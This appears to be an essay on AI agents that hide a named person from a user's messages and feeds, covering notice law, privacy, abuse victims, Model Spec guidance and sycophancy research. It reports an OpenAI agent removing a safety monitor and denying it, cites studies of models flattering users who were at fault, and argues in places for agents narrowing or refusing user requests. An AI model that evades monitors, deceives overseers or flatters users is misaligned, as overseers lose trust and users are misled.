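In *The Brimnes*, an English case from 1974, a ship's owners sent a telex cancelling its hire. The telex arrived during business hours, but the hirer's staff didn't notice it until the next morning. The Court of Appeal held that the notice took effect when it arrived, because a business can't rely on its own failure to read its messages in the normal way. A person who has told her software to hide certain messages seems to have an even weaker excuse.

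The rule varies with the kind of notice. In *Gisda Cyf v Barratt* (2010), a letter dismissing an employee arrived while she was away from home. The UK Supreme Court held that, for her unfair dismissal claim, the dismissal took effect only when she had read the letter or had a reasonable chance to. That rule protects people who are absent through no fault of their own, but it would probably do little for someone who had arranged not to see the letter.

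Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when people have agreed to deal with each other electronically. Unless they agree otherwise, a message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process. It counts even if nobody knows it is there. Ben's message would generally count as received even in a hidden folder.

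In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe* (2017), a law firm missed the deadline for an appeal because its email system had treated a court order as spam. The firm had chosen a setting that deleted suspected spam without telling anyone, against the advice of its technical consultant. A Florida appeal court refused to excuse the missed deadline. Ana's refusal to see a list of hidden items is uncomfortably similar to the firm's choice.

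No court is known to have ruled on a notice that an AI agent hid. Lawyers could point out that the agent had read the message, identified its subject and hidden it on Ana's orders. In England and the United States, the law often treats an employer as knowing what a human secretary learns on the job. Software isn't an agent in that legal sense, but Ana would struggle to argue that the message had never reached her.

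These rules help Ben if he sends Ana a formal notice on behalf of the residents' committee, but not if he needs her to do something. If water is coming through his ceiling from her bathroom, the law may treat her as knowing about it, but that won't get the leak fixed if her agent has hidden his message.

### The file on Ben

An agent that hides someone thoroughly must watch that person more closely than the user ever did. Suppose Ana wants to avoid Ben. Her software can mute him on one social network with only his account name. Her agent needs much more to hide him everywhere, including his addresses, his nicknames, his face, the jobs he holds and the names of people who often mention him. It also has to predict where he will be if it is to keep the two of them apart.

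Ben hasn't agreed to let Ana's agent read his emails, and he can't object if he doesn't know about it. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that when an agent reads a user's inbox, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you". People have always had to trust the recipients of their emails not to show them to others. But the agent also combines what Ben wrote to Ana with what others wrote about him, and keeps the result for as long as she wants him hidden.

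If Ana and Ben lived in the European Union, its General Data Protection Regulation might help Ben. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, which could cover Ana's private mail and photographs but probably not her work email. The exemption doesn't cover the companies that supply her software. A company that decides how to use data about Ben must generally tell him that it has the data, unless, for example, that would take disproportionate effort, and must give him a copy if he asks. A company that only follows Ana's instructions has fewer duties, but when an agent learns and plans for itself, it is hard to tell whether the company is only following instructions.

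Illinois law requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their facial geometry. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims by Illinois users that it had scanned their faces without consent to suggest photo tags. An agent that searched Ana's photos for Ben's face could raise the same issue, and Ben might not even have an account with the agent's maker.

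Deletion is uncertain too. Grantham-Philips reports that OpenAI lets users ask it to delete personal information, but that people's rights depend on where they live. Turning off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. Ana would have some control over the file on Ben, but he would have to discover that it existed before he could ask for its deletion.

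Much of this intrusion comes from wanting a perfect filter. A short list of Ben's addresses, kept on Ana's own computer, would hide most of what he sends her and reveal almost nothing new about him. His nicknames, his face and predictions of where he will be mainly help the agent catch his remaining appearances, which usually occur when other people are trying to tell Ana something.

### When any notice would be dangerous

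Most of what Ben can reasonably ask for depends on his being harmless. Suppose instead that the user is a woman who has left a violent partner, and her agent hides him. Telling him so could provoke him, and it would confirm that her account is active and that his messages had reached her until then. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared women killed by partners or former partners in eleven American cities with other women whose partners had abused them. Separation, especially from a controlling partner, was associated with a higher risk of being killed.

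The victim owes this man no explanation. Strawson's point that people should be able to answer for what they did doesn't require her to listen, since a court can hear him instead. The right to company that Brownlee defends extends even to wrongdoers, but it doesn't entitle him to the victim's company.

Not replying can also be dangerous. In the experiment that Dolan describes, people who had been ghosted kept seeking contact, and a man who gets no reply may turn up at the door. If the agent hides his messages from everyone, nobody will know if he writes that he is on his way. The user may need a friend, a lawyer or a support worker to read what she can't bear to, and the agent should keep the originals in case she needs them in court, but he doesn't have to be told about either.

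Protecting her also means limiting the privacy rights that would help Ben. If an abuser could demand a copy of everything her agent held about him, he might learn that she had hidden him, which messages she had kept and which friends had warned her. In the European Union, a person's right to a copy of their data mustn't harm other people's rights and freedoms, so the company would have grounds to withhold some of it. But the company would first have to recognise the danger, which could be hard because an abuser's request could look just like Ben's.

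Requiring that every excluded person be told would therefore be dangerous, even with an exception for users who can prove abuse. Many victims have no police report or court order, and some have told nobody. Letting users declare the danger without proof would protect these victims better, though Ana could make the same declaration falsely. A mistaken notice could be fatal for a victim, while Ben's losses from a false declaration would usually be smaller and easier to repair. This difference is a strong reason to let users avoid notifying the people they exclude, but it doesn't justify hiding a colleague's budget warnings.

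Hiding people secretly can also help an abuser isolate a victim. A controlling husband who knows his wife's password could tell her agent to hide her sister's messages, reply to them politely and keep no record of doing so. The wife would think her sister had stopped writing, while the sister would think the wife was busy. The sister is the person most likely to help here, and telling her that she has been hidden might give her the first sign that something is wrong.

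## What an agent should do when asked to hide someone

A woman hiding a violent former partner from her email and feeds and a husband secretly hiding his wife's sister from his might type almost the same instruction. An agent can't reliably tell the two cases apart, so its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond. The agent could comply immediately or after asking the user once to reconsider. It could also refuse or narrow the request where other people depend on the contact.

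### Obey, ask once or narrow

One reason for an agent to simply carry out the request is that it knows little about the situation. Ana's agent has heard only her side of the quarrel, and an agent that refused whenever it suspected a petty motive would sometimes refuse someone in danger. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a broader reason. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Few people would want a software company to decide whether Ana should read what Ben writes.

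But this argument supports setting few limits rather than none. A company whose agent won't help with fraud already puts a stranger's interests ahead of its customer's instructions.

The best reason for asking once is that "hide Ben" is a standing instruction. Most requests to an agent take effect once, but this one would apply to about 1,100 items a year if three a day concern Ben, as in the earlier invented example. It therefore seems reasonable to ask Ana to think for a few seconds first. The agent should ask only once, because people approve repeated prompts without reading them. The main weakness of asking is that it protects only Ana. If she says yes, Ben and the team are no better off than if the agent hadn't asked.

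An agent that narrows Ana's request would hide Ben's holiday photos and lunch invitations but deliver his emails about the budget and leave his remarks in the meeting notes. It would refuse outright only if it could hide nothing without causing harm, or if the request required deceiving someone. It narrows the request because hiding everything would also harm Ana's colleagues, who never agreed to it.

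Critics of this policy ask what entitles an agent to overrule its user. One answer is that declining to help Ana doesn't stop her from ignoring Ben's emails herself. That is true for now, but it becomes less convincing as people stop opening their own inboxes. A better answer, at least at work, is that the employer provides the account and can attach conditions to it, though this doesn't cover Ana's personal mail or the residents' committee.

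The agent also needs a way to know who depends on whom. The simplest rule would go by the type of account, with strict limits on hiding people in a work or official account and almost none in a personal one. Nobody would have to judge Ana's motives, but the rule would still fail in some cases, for example when Ben writes to her personal address about a leak in the building.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec implies

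OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives more detailed guidance on such conflicts than most companies have published. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, which ask a model to serve what people actually intend, keep harm low, be honest and open about what it does, leave people able to make their own choices, and show care.

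In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage closest to Ana's case, which concerns anger. OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user would want on reflection, for example when someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act on its own guess about what the user will decide as though they had already decided it. So Ana's agent could ask whether she will still want Ben hidden next month, but it shouldn't quietly keep showing her his messages because it expects her to forgive him.

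This is close to the policy of asking once, except that here the agent can act first and ask later. An agent can't unsend an angry email, so it has to ask before sending one. Ana's agent could hide Ben's posts tonight and ask her about it tomorrow, when she is calmer, because it can easily restore them.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 that compares the new Model Spec with the previous version, gives another example. A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI thinks the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little, instead of ordering immediately or refusing flatly. If Ana had once told her agent that she hoped to make up with Ben, the example would support asking her a similar question. Otherwise,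 the agent would have less reason to ask, and OpenAI also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

Other parts of the Spec protect people in Ben's position. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Those norms probably allow Ana to ignore Ben's holiday photos, but not to circulate minutes that omit his objections.

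OpenAI also wants the model to control its side effects. 日本時事新聞 explains that the model needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. "Hide Ben" is probably too vague to cover declining the meeting where the team settles its budget, so the agent should tell Ana about that consequence and ask for her permission. But even if she gives it, the other people affected still have no say.

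Mowshowitz points out that this rule is now formally weaker. In the previous version, from August 2026, it was a root-level principle, which no user or developer can override. It is now a user-level principle, a default that users can explicitly set aside. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus model about the change, and its answer was that nothing would change in practice, given what users could already do. He still regrets the change. In Ben's case, the side-effects rule therefore supports warning Ana more clearly than it supports limiting what she can do.

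A developer could set the limit, because the Spec ranks developers' instructions above users'. An employer that built its own office agent on an OpenAI model could tell it to always deliver colleagues' work emails, and Ana couldn't override that instruction.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is one of these, since only the user is affected, asking the question has no downside, and hardly anyone would object to it. In Ana's case, following her instruction conflicts with caring for Ben and being honest with the team, and reasonable people disagree about which should give way. Developers would learn much more from a worked example about one colleague hiding another.

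The Spec also describes intended rather than measured behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, but these predate the current version. No known test examines whether a model will hide a colleague on request or what it then tells that colleague. The Spec covers only OpenAI's models, so it gives no guidance on what Meta's Muse would do.

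### When the agent takes the user's side

When Ana asks her agent to hide Ben, she will probably tell it what he did. If the agent replies that she is right to be furious, it could make the quarrel worse before it has hidden anything. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other members vote on who behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases on average. Across a wider range of questions, they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

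Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In each, participants received replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. In two experiments, they imagined being the person at fault and read one reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The table compares people who got endorsing replies with people who got critical ones.

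| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most like Ana's situation, and it produced the smallest effects, though they are still notable for a single conversation. In their messages to the other person, about 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. Neutral wording didn't weaken the effect, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult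 social situations, which is close to Vallor's concern about moral deskilling.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and lacked a control group that talked to no one. So they don't show whether talking to an agent would leave Ana angrier than brooding alone or calling a friend who also took her side.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that had no chat, and had a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investing, sharing money and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, apparently because they still learned something from the chatbot.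 Making the chatbot more sycophantic shrank this effect, but the chats still didn't drive people further apart than having no chat.

None of those decisions involved a grudge. Someone deciding how to invest can learn a fact that changes the answer, whereas Ana's agent has only what she has told it and what is in her accounts. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore seem more relevant to her, but Conlon and Schwardmann's give good reason not to assume that every sympathetic reply does harm.

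Newer models still take users' sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on conflicts from the same Reddit forum, using both the consumer websites and the programming interfaces that developers use. When they combined four kinds of sycophancy, the rate for ChatGPT was 82 percent on the website and 64 percent through the programming interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic on their websites, but DeepSeek was more sycophantic through its programming interface. Some of this may be ordinary tact, since Klem and Peters counted softened criticism and emotional validation as sycophancy.

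Klem and Peters also ran a test whose results are harder to explain as tact. They described 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told both people that they weren't at fault. DeepSeek did this in 43 percent of conflicts on its website and 82 percent through the programming interface. ChatGPT did it 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the programming interface. If Ana and Ben each complained to an agent, both might hear that the other was to blame. Because results varied so much between versions of the same model, developers should test the finished agent, not only the model inside it.

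Companies might not lose customers by making their agents less flattering. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people critical to gushing replies to work and personal conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted endorsing replies more, because that study compared endorsing replies only with critical ones.

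It is probably safest for Ana's agent to follow her instruction without expressing an opinion of Ben. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval, and Ana could easily read "Done, he won't bother you again" that way. The agent could instead say "I'll hide Ben's posts, and his emails about the budget will still arrive," which only describes what will happen.

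### Settings that decide how much harm a filter does

Whichever policy a developer chooses, the agent could ask users why they want someone hidden, since fear and resentment call for different filters. But users can lie, and people in danger shouldn't have to describe what happened to them to get help. Asking also invites Ana to retell the quarrel to software that may take her side. It would be more useful to ask whether she is worried about her safety and whether the person might need to reach her about anything important. She should be able to skip both questions. The agent could use her answers to set up the filter without deciding who was right.

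A time limit on hiding someone is attractive because resentment often fades, and a break from someone seems more likely to help if it ends. But if the filter simply lapsed, a stalking victim could open her inbox to a threat. When the limit is reached, the agent should therefore ask the user to review the filter, and keep hiding the person until the user answers. Even the question could stir up the quarrel, but it needn't name anyone. The agent could ask, "One of your filters is three months old. Do you want to look at it?" It should probably ask about changes to meetings much sooner, because they affect the whole team and Ana can't recover a meeting she has missed.

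Exceptions for emergencies and duties are the most justified because they prevent the worst outcomes with little burden on the user. They are hard to get right, because an agent will sometimes fail to recognise an urgent message, and a hostile sender could exploit an exception based on content by marking every message as an emergency. Fixed rules would work better where possible, such as always delivering anything in the budget thread or from the committee's official address. For users who are afraid of the sender, the agent could send apparent emergencies to a friend or support worker who has agreed to read them.

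A weekly digest of what the agent has hidden would let Ana catch its mistakes, but it would also remind her of Ben every week. At the invented error rates, the digest would list about 28 items, 20 about Ben and 8 hidden by mistake. If the agent left out everything from Ben's known addresses and accounts, the list would be shorter and still include all 8 mistakes. Ana would see that the agent had hidden an expense claim from the other Ben, along with a few messages in which colleagues mentioned the Ben she asked it to hide. The shorter digest wouldn't show her an urgent message from Ben himself, so she would still need the exceptions.

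A user who refuses any digest should still get a straight answer when she asks a question. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the Model Spec's new rules about memory, reports that the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. By the same reasoning, if Ana asks whether she has missed anything about the leak, her agent should check the hidden folder too.

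There is a good case for banning inferred exclusion, where an agent hides someone without being asked, because a user who never decided to hide someone is unlikely to reconsider it. Under OpenAI's rules, according to KIberblick, the model should likewise distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. In unclear or sensitive cases, it should ask or state its assumption instead of deciding silently. An angry remark about a neighbour is therefore not an instruction to hide them.

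Any ban on inference should leave room for some guesses. Spam filters have to guess which strangers a user doesn't want to hear from, and a stalker may open a new account every day, so an agent should be allowed to work out that a new account belongs to someone the user has already named. The ban should cover only guesses that she would like someone else hidden as well. It should probably cover suggestions too, because people in Popowski and colleagues' study readily adopted ideas that came from the interviewing model. An agent that asked "Shall I hide Ben's friends as well?" might lead the user to want them hidden when she hadn't before.

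The hardest question is what the agent should say if Ben, or Ben's own agent, asks whether Ana has seen his message. It could tell the truth, lie, ignore the question or decline to answer. Telling the truth might endanger some users. A lie such as "Yes, she's looking into it" leaves Ben relying on help that isn't coming, and it conflicts with OpenAI's description of honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model does. The agent should decline to answer, which protects Ana's privacy without deceiving anyone.

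But declining reveals who is hidden if agents do it only for hidden people. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who ask are hidden. If agents decline to answer only those 2, anyone who gets a refusal knows that he is hidden. If agents also decline to answer half of the other 98, because many users keep their reading habits private, a refusal raises the chance that the person is hidden from 2 percent to only about 4 percent. If agents decline to answer everyone, a refusal reveals nothing. So developers would have to make declining the normal response for all users, including those who hide nobody.

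Ben would still need a way to get things done. Ana's agent could add the same line to all her work emails, saying that software filters her inbox and that urgent budget questions should go to a shared address. Ben could then reach someone who would answer, without learning from the line that Ana had singled him out. But he also wouldn't learn that she resents him, so the line doesn't address Strawson's point about answering for oneself.

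### Five requests

The table applies the three policies to Ana and to four other people who might ask an agent to hide someone.

| Request | Carry it out | Ask once, then carry it out | Refuse or narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalking victim hides the stalker | Hide everything | Hide everything at once, then ask only about safety | Hide everything |
| Ana hides Ben | Hide everything and rearrange meetings | Ask if she will want this in three months, then do the same | Hide posts, photos and social invitations, but not work or committee business |
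| An adult hides an estranged parent | Hide everything | Ask about news of serious illness or death, then hide the rest | Hide everything, unless the parent depends on the adult |
| A manager hides a subordinate | Hide everything | Ask, then hide everything if the manager confirms | Refuse on work accounts until someone else takes over as manager |
| A councillor hides a critic | Hide everything | Ask, then hide everything if the councillor confirms | Hide the critic on private accounts and pass official mail to staff |

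All three policies protect the stalking victim, because her stalker has no claim to reach her and the agent has no reason to narrow the filter. But asking her whether she might feel differently in three months would be insulting, and making her answer before the filter starts would leave her exposed. The agent should hide him immediately and only then ask whether someone she trusts should read his messages. If the stalker works in her office, an agent that narrows the filter by account might still deliver his work emails. Her employer should be able to lift that limit quickly by giving the work to someone else.

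Asking Ana once leads to the same result as carrying out her request, unless she changes her mind. Narrowing the request changes the result whatever she answers. She would lose the parts that damage the team, such as edited minutes and meetings at times Ben can't make, but she would keep most of the relief, because she wouldn't see him in her feeds, searches or old photographs. She would still see his name in her work inbox most days. This will seem intrusive to someone who thinks her attention is entirely her own, but mild to someone who thinks the team has a claim on it.

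A question from the agent could matter most to a user who hides an estranged parent. Suppose an adult son hides his father, and his agent also hides his sister's messages that mention their father. If the father became seriously ill and died, the son might not find out until after the funeral, when changing the setting would be too late. The agent could ask once whether he would want to hear about a serious illness. Many people cut off a parent because of abuse, so it should accept a no and not raise the subject again. Most parents don't depend on an adult child for anything that only the child can provide, so an agent that narrows requests would usually hide the father as asked. It would make an exception if the son managed his father's money or had legal authority over his medical care.

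The policies disagree most sharply about the manager. A manager who resents an employee may readily confirm the instruction, so asking for confirmation once gives the employee almost no protection. The employee depends on the manager and can't simply go to someone else while that manager remains in charge. An agent that carried out the request would help the manager keep power over the employee while avoiding the duties that come with it. Refusing on work accounts is easier to justify here than in any of the other cases, partly because the employer almost certainly wants the manager to read the employee's messages. The manager could still hide the employee's posts from a personal social media feed.

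How the agent should handle the councillor's request depends on what the critic writes. Suppose he sends forty insulting emails a month, and one of them also reports a broken streetlight outside a school. The councillor needn't read the insults, but somebody at the council should see the report. An agent that narrows the request would pass the critic's official mail to a member of staff, who could deal with the streetlight and notice if the insults turned into threats. A councillor who answers all the mail alone would have to rely on the agent to pick out the streetlight report, and the agent would make some mistakes.

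Forwarding the critic's mail to staff can also keep the criticism from reaching the councillor. If the critic objects that the council is spending too much on a car park, staff may file this as an opinion that needs no action, and the councillor won't hear it. A councillor may decide to ignore one persistent opponent, but if the agent took that decision as a general preference and started hiding other people who complained about the car park, the councillor could go into the vote believing that nobody objected.
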